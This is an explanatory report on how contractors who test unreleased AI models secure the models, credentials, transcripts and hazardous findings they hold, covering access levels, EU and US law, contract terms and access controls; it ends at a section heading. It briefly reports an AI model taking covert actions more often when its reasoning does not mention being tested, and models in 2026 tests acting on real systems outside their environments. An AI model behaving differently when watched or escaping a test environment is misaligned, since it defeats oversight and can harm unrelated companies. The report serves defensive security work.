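# Information security and the handling of hazardous findings by contractors who test AI models

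## What testing contractors hold and why it is sensitive

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models, which are programs that answer written requests with text or computer code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Before releasing a new model, a developer tests whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it misleads its users. The developer's own staff do most of this work. Testing contractors are outside organisations that do some of it under an agreement, sometimes without pay. They need things that a developer gives almost nobody else, including the pre-release model, a version that the public cannot yet use, often with its safeguards switched off. By the end of testing, they also hold records of the model's most harmful outputs.

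### Why developers bring in outsiders

A team that has spent months on a model is badly placed to find its own mistakes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists blind spots and self-confirmation among the problems that independent testing guards against. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, described three jobs for outsiders in a 2025 report. They can check the developer's tests by rerunning them or reviewing the method, apply their own methods to see whether the developer's conclusions hold up, or supply expertise that the developer lacks, for instance about pathogens. What a contractor holds depends largely on the job. Checking the developer's tests requires access to its internal documents, while running independent tests requires long hands-on use of the model.

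Few organisations can do this rigorously and securely, according to the Forum, so the same names recur:

- Irregular is a cybersecurity company. It runs simulated attacks to see what a model could do for an attacker and how well the model itself resists one. OpenAI cites its results in the safety reports for three models, according to Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, and SecurityWeek, a trade publication, relays the company's claim to millions of dollars in annual revenue.
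- SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit. It is behind the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the outside tests that OpenAI names.
- METR measures autonomy: how substantial a task a model can complete without help.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) mentions pre-release work with all the leading developers.

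Government institutes test models too, but they are state bodies and not contractors in this sense.

### What a tester can see

Most contractors never receive the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. These stay on the developer's servers, and the contractor uses the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The contractor's software sends a prompt with a credential, usually a secret key tied to an account. The developer's server checks the credential, runs the model and returns the answer.

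How much information testers receive along with a model's answer, and how much they may change, varies between engagements. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to describe this variation, each including everything in the level before.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer discloses |
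|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read outputs, including from training snapshots and from versions without refusal training; read the model's raw reasoning; switch input and output filters on or off | The model's standing instructions; topics left out of its training data; a list of safeguards and how well the filters perform |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Train the model further on the tester's own data (fine-tuning); see the probability assigned to each piece of output text; see how the filters classified each message | Tool configurations and run-time settings; a detailed description of the developer's own test methods |
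| AL3 (white-box) | View and alter the model's internal states as it runs; fine-tune towards any objective; test the filters separately from the model | A breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; collections of prompts for attacking the safeguards |

The levels rank how far a tester can look inside a model, which is a poor guide to how much damage a leak would do. AL1 already covers a model with no refusal training and its filters off, which is all a criminal needs to get help with an attack.

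The labels are not yet stable either. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the same three names but define them differently in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported study for the London defence think tank RUSI. In their version, raw reasoning first appears at AL2, and AL3 includes the weights. For Charnock and colleagues, a developer can offer AL3 through an API without the weights leaving its servers. This second definition is more useful for security because it separates deep insight into a model from possession of it.

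In practice, testers mostly have AL1 access with pieces of AL2. Charnock and colleagues found examples of developers allowing fine-tuning or revealing output probabilities, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside tester that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Testers want deeper access. Apollo Research argues that they need it to study "evaluation awareness", because models sometimes behave better when their reasoning mentions that they may be in a test. In a joint project between Apollo and OpenAI, researchers removed such passages from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Testers can't run that experiment through ordinary queries because it requires editing the model's reasoning midway. Apollo has an interest in getting deeper access, but if developers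 accept its argument, contractors will hold more sensitive material than they do now.

### What the contractor holds

Anyone who obtains a testing contractor's credentials can do whatever the contractor could do with them. Hurel and colleagues consider state-backed groups and criminals the likely thieves, and they give an example from outside AI testing. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. The attackers used the tokens to copy large volumes of data, then searched it for more passwords and keys. Like Drift, a testing contractor is a trusted outsider with access to someone else's system.

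**A reduced-safeguard version** is a model supplied without some of its usual filters, monitoring or refusal training. The most extreme kind is the "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including a harmful one. There is already demand for such models. WormGPT, a tool for phishing and malware that appeared in 2023, was made by fine-tuning a small, freely available model on malicious data. An unreleased helpful-only model from a leading developer would be worth far more to the same customers. The contractor's own staff could also misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues raise the case of a malicious tester who asks the helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack.

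**Transcripts.** A transcript records the prompts and outputs of a test run, any use of tools and, where the developer supplies it, the model's reasoning. Cancelling a contractor's credentials does not remove the transcripts already on its disk. These may contain details about specific pathogens or a working way past a safeguard, which would help someone planning an attack. Rival developers could also use them for distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of another. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models through ordinary access. A contractor probably holds too few transcripts to copy a model this way, though raw reasoning is valuable even in small amounts.

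**Private test questions and answers** often belong to the contractor. If they leak into a model's training data, the model can score well on the test regardless of its real ability, and the test loses its value for every developer that relies on it. This can happen by accident, when someone collects a publicly accessible file as training text. A developer that wants a good score would also have a motive to seek out the questions and answers. In biology and cybersecurity, the answer key also contains expert knowledge about dangerous work.

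**The developer's confidential documents.** Competitors would look in these for how the company chose and prepared its training data, and attackers would look for filter thresholds and lists of known weaknesses. Business Insider reported that an Anthropic contractor had left guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning in a folder that anyone could open. That firm worked on training rather than testing, and Hurel and colleagues mention no evidence that anyone misused the contents. Some confidential information is never written down, and Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who work for several developers can carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

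Contractors rarely have a model's weights. The best-known leak of weights came after Meta deliberately released its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. States and competitors are the most likely to want a leading developer's weights, because a copy gives them the result of the research and training without the cost.

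No case in that list involves a contractor leaking a closed model it was testing. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Charnock and colleagues call leaks of proprietary information by outside testers unlikely. The harms below are therefore inferred mostly from what the material is, rather than from past incidents.

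### A stolen key and a stolen model

A thief who obtains a contractor's key must still send every request through the developer's servers, where staff can notice odd traffic, limit the volume and cancel the key. After that, the thief has only the answers already collected. If the thief obtains the model's weights instead, they can run the copy on their own hardware, where the developer sees none of the traffic and no one can recall it. They can also use fine-tuning to remove any refusal training the copy still has.

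The two are not entirely separate. Researchers have used output probabilities, an AL2 feature, to work out a model's internal dimensions, and Hurel and colleagues cite work that recovered part of a commercial model through queries. The longer a thief uses a key undetected, the more material they can also collect for distillation.

OpenAI offers some testers "zero-data retention", under which it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. This keeps a contractor's questions private from the developer. After a theft, though, the developer would presumably have less of a record of what the thief asked the model.

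### Three different harms

If confidential material leaks, the developer may lose trade secrets, a commercial loss that falls mainly on the company. Someone who misuses the model itself has a capable system without its safeguards and can use it to attack other people. The developer can stop this by cutting off access, provided the weights are still secure. Findings can be misused without any access to the model. If a test produced a workable recipe or a reliable way around a safeguard, a reader can act on it years later, perhaps with a different model.

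The usual name for this last danger comes from philosophy. Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms, of which three matter most here:

- A *data hazard* lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A transcript with working instructions is one.
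- An *idea hazard* needs no details. Sometimes the bare demonstration that a thing is possible is enough to set a capable person to work, and a one-line finding that a certain kind of request defeats a model's filters could do that.
- An *attention hazard* arises from pointing at something already public. An attacker faces a huge number of options, and a report on where a model gives the most help narrows the search.

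So redacting the technical details of a finding removes only part of the risk. Bostrom also warned that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress information may conclude that it is valuable.

His definition is broader than the usual one in AI testing because it also covers lost trade secrets, which he called an intellectual property hazard. But it is limited to true information, which is awkward for contractors because they often cannot tell without trying it whether a recipe in a transcript would work. It is sensible to assume that it would. A hazardous finding, then, is any test result or output that could aid misuse, whether or not it is a commercial secret. Contracts tend to classify information differently. The excerpts that OpenAI has published treat all outputs of its unreleased models as confidential, whether the output is a harmless poem or a working exploit.

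### Breach and containment failure

A breach is unauthorised access to a model, credential, transcript or finding, or the loss or disclosure of one. An intruder or a dishonest employee may cause a breach deliberately, or a folder with the wrong settings may cause one by accident. Hurel and colleagues call the deliberate cases "adversarial exploitation" and the accidental ones "unintentional compromise".

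A containment failure occurs when a contractor gives a model tools and a simulated network to attack, and the model acts on real systems outside the test environment. Several such cases came to light in 2026. These failures can happen without any leak of confidential information. The injured party may be an unrelated company that has signed no agreement and does not know a test is under way.

Hurel and colleagues have a third category, "model misbehaviour", for conduct that departs from what the developer intended, but it does not exactly match containment failure. A model told to break into a target, on a network that someone left connected to the internet by mistake, may attack a real company while following its instructions. This is a containment failure because the action reached a system outside the test environment, whatever the model was trying to do. An event can also be both a containment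 failure and a breach. If a model gets out of its test environment and posts the contractor's credentials on a public site, the contractor has to warn both the developer and the outside victim.

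## Which laws, contracts and standards bind a contractor

Whether a contractor has a legal duty to give those warnings, or to keep a developer's material safe, depends mainly on what it has signed. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York place their security duties on developers, and those duties usually bind a contractor only if the developer writes them into an agreement. These laws also let developers choose most of the security terms, so a contractor whose agreement contains few of them may have very few duties. Older laws on trade secrets and computer misuse, however, apply to contractors directly.

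### How a duty reaches a contractor

A flow-down clause is a contract term that extends one party's duty to its contractors and subcontractors. In American defence procurement, for example, a company that handles certain sensitive defence information must protect it to a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. The company must also put the same requirement into its contract with any subcontractor that will receive the information. That contract binds the subcontractor even if it never deals with the Pentagon directly.

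In AI testing, the chain might start with a state law that requires a developer to describe how it secures its unreleased models. The developer decides that its practices should cover outside testers, so its agreement requires the contractor to use hardware security keys and report lost credentials. If the contractor then hires a freelance virologist to grade a model's answers, it has to put the same terms in her agreement for them to bind her.

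Normally, only the parties to each agreement can enforce it. If the virologist leaks a transcript, the developer can sue the contractor and the contractor can sue the virologist. The state can act only against the developer, and only if the developer has broken its own duties. Someone harmed by the leak has signed none of these agreements, so they would have to rely on general law, such as negligence.

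Some testing may be done without a contract. Hurel and colleagues assume that either a contract or a memorandum of understanding governs access. A memorandum often records what two organisations intend to do without creating legally enforceable duties, though this depends on its wording.

For each of seven security risks, they recommend technical, procedural and contractual measures and name who is responsible. They assign every technical measure to the developer and every contractual measure to the developer and contractor jointly. No measure is the contractor's responsibility alone. This fits the idea that a contractor's duties come mostly from agreements, but the list is advice drawn from expert workshops, and actual contracts may differ.

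### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and places it on the market. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. A testing contractor is not a provider, so it has no duties under this article.

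The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must bring in independent external evaluators as well as run its own tests. It is exempt if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed assessment, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk and in model testing, as well as appropriate information-security protocols. If it will see commercial secrets, it must also have agreed to protect them.

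A signatory cannot count a contractor with poor security as a qualified evaluator, though the contractor does not itself break the Code, which it never signed. The Code does not define which protocols are "appropriate". The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence, so officials are at least working on the question.

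Signatories to the Code promise evaluators enough access, information, time and resources, including access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that the Code also does not define appropriate access. A developer and a contractor therefore have to agree on how much the contractor sees and how well it must protect what it sees.

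The chapter's own security commitment covers the developer's defences. A signatory sets a security goal naming the kinds of attacker it means to withstand, including insiders, and protects its models against theft and unauthorised access. Many of the detailed measures concern unreleased model weights. Measures such as background checks also apply to contractors who could access the weights, but the developer is responsible for running those checks. Most testing contractors hold other material, such as transcripts and private test questions, which receives much less attention.

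A signatory may not undermine an external test by storing or analysing the evaluator's prompts and the model's outputs without the evaluator's express permission. This rule protects the contractor from the developer, but it has the same trade-off as OpenAI's zero-data retention.

#### Experts whom the Commission appoints

Some outside testers work for the regulator. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to determine compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work, and it can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. These powers apply from August 2026, and a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

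Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation" to keep information confidential. They must protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. An expert appointed under Article 92 is plainly covered, so this is the clearest case of an AI law binding an outside tester who has no contract with the developer.

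It is less clear whether Article 78 also covers a contractor that a developer hires. The article more naturally refers to people who do the authorities' work, though one could argue that such a contractor is also "involved" in applying the Act because it helps the developer comply. A developer would be unwise to rely on this wider reading in place of a confidentiality agreement.

### California and New York

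California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised copying or changes and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

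SB 53 does not require a developer to hire an outside tester, but the developer must disclose its approach to outside testing. The law gives the tester no security duties. The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

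As in the EU, the security provision focuses on weights. A developer could describe excellent protection for its weights without mentioning what happens to the transcripts on a contractor's laptop. If it chose to cover contractors in its public framework, the law would require it to follow that framework, and it would have a strong reason to put matching terms into its agreements with them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's SB 53 and also places its duties on the developer. It requires large developers to write and publish safety protocols, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states also require incident reports, but the deadlines differ.

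Two Californian bills from 2025 dealt more directly with outside assessors. SB 813, as introduced, would have had the state recognise private bodies that certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Bills like these would create an authority that could set security conditions for assessors and remove those that fail to meet them.

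How to handle access to proprietary information is still a research topic. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists this as one of its four research questions, along with matters such as who pays the verifier.

### Laws that bind the contractor directly

Trade-secret law in the United States and the EU can restrict what a contractor does with a developer's material even when the agreement between them is weak. It protects information that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and subject to reasonable efforts by its owner to keep it secret. A contractor that discloses or uses such information in breach of a duty of confidence can face a court order and damages.

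Developers insist on confidentiality agreements because trade-secret law requires reasonable efforts to keep information secret. A company that gives a tester its filter thresholds without such an agreement weakens its claim that they were secret. American law also limits these agreements. A person who discloses a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, in confidence and solely to report a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under trade-secret law.

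Trade-secret law is poorly suited to hazardous findings. If a model uses published papers to assemble instructions for growing a pathogen, the instructions may be dangerous without being a trade secret. Export-control and classification law can apply to some weapons-related material, but neither covers everything a developer or contractor would want to keep from spreading.

The main American law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person goes beyond authorised access by entering areas of a computer that are off limits, but not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. If a contractor's employee used a valid key to get a helpful-only model to write malware, the queries might therefore not break the Act, though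 they would break the testing agreement, and using the malware against someone would be a crime.

The Act also requires intent, so it does not easily cover a containment failure that began with a misconfigured network. The injured company would probably have a better case suing the contractor, the developer or both for negligence.

Data-protection law applies only if the material includes personal data, and most test questions contain none. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that processes personal data on another's behalf (a processor) to have a contract that limits it to documented instructions. The contract must also cover confidentiality, security, inspection by the customer, deletion or return of the data, and equivalent terms for subcontractors. The processor also has its own legal duty to keep the data secure, and can be fined up to €10 million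 or 2% of worldwide turnover for breaching it. The AI laws contain no equivalent list of required contract terms for transcripts full of weapons-relevant outputs.

### What the agreements contain

A testing agreement usually covers matters similar to those on the GDPR's list, but the parties have to negotiate the terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a developer, proposes that an agreement cover four areas: access rights, security and information handling, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. Conflicts arise among these areas, mostly because terms that keep material secure also give the developer power over the people judging its model.

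More is public about confidentiality than about the other contract terms. OpenAI's blanket confidentiality rule for the outputs of its unreleased models spares testers from deciding case by case what is sensitive, but they need the company's consent to quote even a harmless answer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for openness about the nature of an evaluator's access and the broader terms of the evaluation. A clause that made the agreement itself confidential would hinder that openness.

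A permitted-use clause limits what the contractor may do with the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend a strict ban on logging outputs the way someone would for distillation. Such a ban could be difficult to draft because a contractor has to log outputs to do its job, and the difference between logging for testing and logging for distillation may come down to volume and purpose.

Contractors also impose limits on developers. In its published assessment principles, SecureBio forbids developers to train on any part of its tests. It also withholds solutions and scoring information for the private tests it runs on developers' behalf, which is sensible because outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has obeyed the training ban. SecureBio may decline to run a test if the protections against its harmful use are inadequate, and it claims that its procedures would hold up against misuse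 even if a developer broke the contract.

Another recommended term requires the contractor to delete the data it holds when the work ends, which limits what a later intruder can steal. But deletion conflicts with scientific practice. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to retain full logs of inputs, outputs and the model's interactions with its environment. Without these logs, nobody can properly check a disputed result.

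A contractor that has deleted everything cannot defend its findings if the developer challenges them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions escrow as a possible compromise, with a third party holding the evaluator's notes. It also warns that too much developer control over notes and records could damage the assessment's independence or credibility. A fixed retention period would probably be enough for ordinary transcripts. The most hazardous transcripts are harder to handle because escrow creates another place from which they could leak.

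Audit rights let a customer inspect its supplier's security. Hurel and colleagues recommend a compulsory assessment of a contractor's security before it receives access. If the developer does the inspecting, it may see other clients' secrets or private test questions that it should not see, because a contractor may keep them on the same systems. An independent check, such as certification to the general information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, avoids this problem. Certification shows that a firm manages its security systematically, but it was not designed for helpful-only models or pathogen protocols.

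Contracts need a separate clause on subcontractors because testing often relies on outside specialists. The developer can require the contractor to get its approval before bringing anyone in, and can insist that subcontractors follow the same confidentiality and deletion terms. Contracts also need an end date for access and a duty to report both breaches and dangerous capabilities. Hurel and colleagues suggest setting the deadline for reporting dangerous capabilities in hours.

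The developer wants compensation if the contractor leaks something, while the contractor wants assurance that the developer will not sue it for attacking a model as part of the test or for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Hurel and colleagues include waivers or "safe harbour" terms for good-faith research. The EU Code similarly protects research access after a model's release. It bars signatories from taking legal action over testing, provided that evaluators do not, for example, deliberately disrupt the service or create a significant danger to the public.

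A small nonprofit can pay only what its assets and insurance allow, however high the liability limit in its contract. The loss from a leak of a leading model's secrets could be many times larger. The threat of losing future access may be a better incentive, but the developer could also use it to influence the contractor's conclusions.

#### Which terms are public

Outsiders can see statements of principle and some extracts from agreements, but the details that determine how much protection an agreement gives are harder to see. SecureBio's principles are unusually detailed, yet they contain no retention period, no limit on liability and no description of any right for a developer to inspect SecureBio's systems.

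Some contract terms may not be settled yet. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October 2026, and that funding, access and reporting lines remained open questions across the industry. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees, saying they had violated policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an agreement that specifies what the developer's staff may tell a contractor would protect people on both sides.

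### Voluntary rules and standards

The White House accord of September 2026 adds little to the law that binds contractors, because it is voluntary and they are not parties to it. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. The accord may give more outsiders access to unreleased models before anyone has agreed how those outsiders should protect them.

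Contractors have written their own standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), through the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations. It covers sufficient access and resources, conflicts of interest, autonomy over the analysis, transparency about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio helped develop the standard and has published an account of how it complies.

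To stay independent, SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on its results, and it controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in the report. It also asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what the model could do if someone defeated the safeguards. Using these versions improves the test but leaves SecureBio holding more dangerous material.

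SecureBio's account discusses which sensitive information to leave out of a public report. It does not describe how to store transcripts, vet staff or respond to a theft, so a contractor could follow all of it and still have a badly protected server.

AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have some bearing on security. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the standard for requiring a contractor to disclose that a competitor owns part of it without expressly barring the competitor from controlling it. He also argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He is a harsh critic who regards the evaluations as captured by the industry, and his concern is bias. But the same gaps could also expose confidential information, even if every report were fair. A developer that controlled a testing contractor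 might learn what its rivals were about to release, and a tester with a job offer from one company may know another's secrets.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, has not filled the gap either. It describes its 2025 report on third-party assessments as an account of current and emerging practice, and notes that prescribed standards did not exist. It recognises some of the security problems, such as the need for documents about safeguards to be complete enough to review without showing an attacker how to defeat them. It also recognises that an outsider may be unable to repeat a test if the developer cannot share its infrastructure securely. The Forum planned a further publication relating its terms to testing standards in other industries.

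In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving third parties access to frontier models. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance that specifically addresses third-party evaluators, but it focuses on getting reliable measurements from automated tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of models that act with tools, which are among the most sensitive work contractors do. At the end of September, NPR still described evaluators as working without uniform rules and in a weaker position than the companies they assess.

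The table sets out the rules by whom they bind. "Developer" here means only those developers that meet each law's threshold.

| Rule | Who is bound | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Developer | Test the model; provide adequate cybersecurity | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Developers that sign | Use qualified external evaluators; meet a stated security goal | None of its own; the developer may find it harder to show compliance with the Act |
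| EU AI Act, Article 92 (from August 2026) | Developer | Give the Commission and its experts access for an evaluation | Same maximum as Article 55 |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 (since August 2025) | Authorities and others applying the Act, including appointed experts | Keep information confidential | No specific fine for an expert in the Act; other EU or national law may apply |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developer | Publish and follow a safety framework, including security for unreleased weights | Up to $1 million per violation |
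| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Write and publish safety protocols | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Trade-secret and computer-misuse law | Contractor and developer | Do not misuse secrets or enter systems without authorisation | Court orders and damages; criminal penalties in some cases |
| GDPR, where a contractor processes personal data for a developer | Contractor and developer | Secure the data; agree the compulsory contract terms | For the contractor's security duty, up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
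| Testing agreement | Contractor and developer | Whatever they negotiate | Damages, termination, loss of future access |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No one legally; six companies signed | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | None |
| AEF-1 | Contractors that adopt it, voluntarily | Meet conditions on access, independence, transparency and sensitive information | None in law; damage to reputation |

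## Controlling access to the unreleased model

The law leaves most security terms to negotiation, so a developer and its contractor must agree on who may use the model, by what route and for how long. The taskforce behind the RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues tried to give them a common starting point. With Google's support, it held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including testers, security specialists and people from leading developers. It produced a table of controls and a matrix that rates the risks of each kind of access.

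### How RUSI matches access to risk

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories:

- *Model theft* is copying the weights, or imitating the model closely through distillation.
- *Capability reconstruction* is learning enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
- *Model manipulation* is changing the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave.
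- *Jailbreak or safety bypass* is getting past the safeguards with clever prompts while the model stays the same.
- *Accidental exposure* is a leak through error or poor procedure.
- *Credential compromise* is the theft of a login or key.
- *Access persistence* is access that stays open after the agreed period, so that someone can exploit it.

The matrix also has a column for weaponisation (using a model to do real harm), which is treated as an outcome of the other seven.

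Each rating describes how much a kind of access contributes to a threat. "High" means the access is a primary route, without which the attack would be much harder. "Medium" means it helps noticeably, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

| Risk | Sending queries and reading outputs | Changing the model's internals |
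|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | High |

Unlike testers who can only send queries, testers with write access can edit the model's internals. They might remove a safeguard or plant a backdoor that later users inherit. A forgotten account is also more dangerous if it has write access, because its holder could keep changing the model. Hurel and colleagues consider write access the riskiest kind overall. Much of that danger depends on which copy the tester can edit. If the developer provides a separate copy and deletes it after testing, a backdoor planted in it never reaches the public.

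The query row probably understates the risk for many testing contractors because it doesn't distinguish between an ordinary model and one with reduced safeguards. A helpful-only model has almost no safeguards to bypass, so a thief who gets the key can ask for attack code at once. A medium rating for weaponisation seems too low in that case.

Another row of the matrix covers access to test data and results, which contractors hold in large amounts. Hurel and colleagues rate this kind of access among the least risky overall but rate its risk of accidental exposure as high. Both ratings are fair for a folder of transcripts, which cannot be used to change a model but is easy to leave unsecured.

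These ratings are expert judgements informed by published research and known incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and want to refine them with data from real engagements. They list credential compromise among the risks of access to a model's tools and connections, which can include login tokens, yet the matrix marks that combination as not applicable. A developer would do better to use the matrix as a checklist than to add up its scores.

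A larger gap is that the table of controls has no entry for model manipulation, even though manipulation is the main reason for ranking write access highest. The closest measure, "sandboxed fine-tuning" (fine-tuning in an isolated environment), is listed under jailbreaks.

Making the developer at least partly responsible for every control makes sense for the login system, which the developer runs, but less sense for controls that depend on what happens in the contractor's office. The developer can issue a security key, but it cannot see whether a tester leaves a laptop unlocked, and it may not know that someone has resigned. Where responsibility is joint, each side needs a named person, or each may assume that the other is doing the work.

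### The controls in order of use

**Identity checks** take place before anyone creates an account. The developer confirms that the named person exists, works for the contractor and has a role in the test. Without these checks, an impostor could get a valid login by asking for one. Staff vetting separately covers whether the real person is trustworthy.

Developers already check some customers who want fewer safeguards. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which Hurel and colleagues describe, vets security researchers before letting them use more permissive models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar process, in which Anthropic verifies that an organisation is legitimate, takes basic security measures and has followed Anthropic's usage policy. Vetted users are exempt from certain filters, which Anthropic can switch back on if it suspects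 misuse. A developer could do the same for a contractor, removing only the filters that would interfere with the test.

**Hardware security keys** are small devices that protect the login by answering a mathematical challenge from the website, using a secret that never leaves the device. The answer works only for the genuine website's address, so an attacker who lures a tester to a convincing fake page gets nothing they can reuse. Passwords and codes from a phone protect much less against fake pages.

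Hardware keys can't protect every request, because a test may send thousands overnight with nobody there to touch a device. The contractor's software has to use a stored token instead, and the attackers in the Drift case got their access through stolen tokens. A sensible compromise is for the tester to log in with the hardware key and receive a token that expires after a few hours, so that it is useless to a thief who finds it in a log file a month later.

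**Least privilege** limits what a valid account can reach. After login confirms a user's identity, the system should separately check whether that person may use this particular model. Without this check, a single login can open every model on the same server. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting API connections to the defined task. An account for a biology test would then work with only one version of one model.

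Charnock and colleagues add separation of duties, a common control in other industries. The person who requests wider access should not also approve it. Anthropic uses a related measure, two-party authorisation, among its protections for model weights. Both measures prevent one dishonest or careless employee from authorising access alone.

**Separate accounts** make it possible to tell testers apart. If five people share a login and one of them copies a file, the record doesn't show which one. When one of them leaves, the other four need a new login. Hurel and colleagues list poor sharing of testers' credentials as a risk even when testers can only query the model. Each project should also have its own accounts, so that a key left over from the last test does not work on the next model.

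**Logging** records who connected, when, and what they did. It doesn't stop a theft, but without it a theft can continue for months unnoticed. A contractor testing safeguards may legitimately send thousands of malicious prompts in a day, so an alarm triggered by such prompts is of little use. Better warning signs are an unfamiliar location, a sudden rise in volume, or a request for a model outside the assignment. The developer can monitor all of these without reading the contractor's prompts, so this monitoring is compatible with zero-data retention.

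Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that **expire automatically**, so that access ends even if nobody remembers to close the account. The drawback is that a test will occasionally stop halfway because nobody asked for an extension.

**Closing accounts by hand** is still necessary, because a tester may leave or lose a laptop before the expiry date. Hurel and colleagues recommend termination checklists and searches for dormant accounts. The developer has to cancel tokens as well as logins, since a token can keep working after the account that created it is disabled. The developer also has to know when a tester leaves, so the agreement should require the contractor to report departures the same day.

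### The Claude Mythos Preview case

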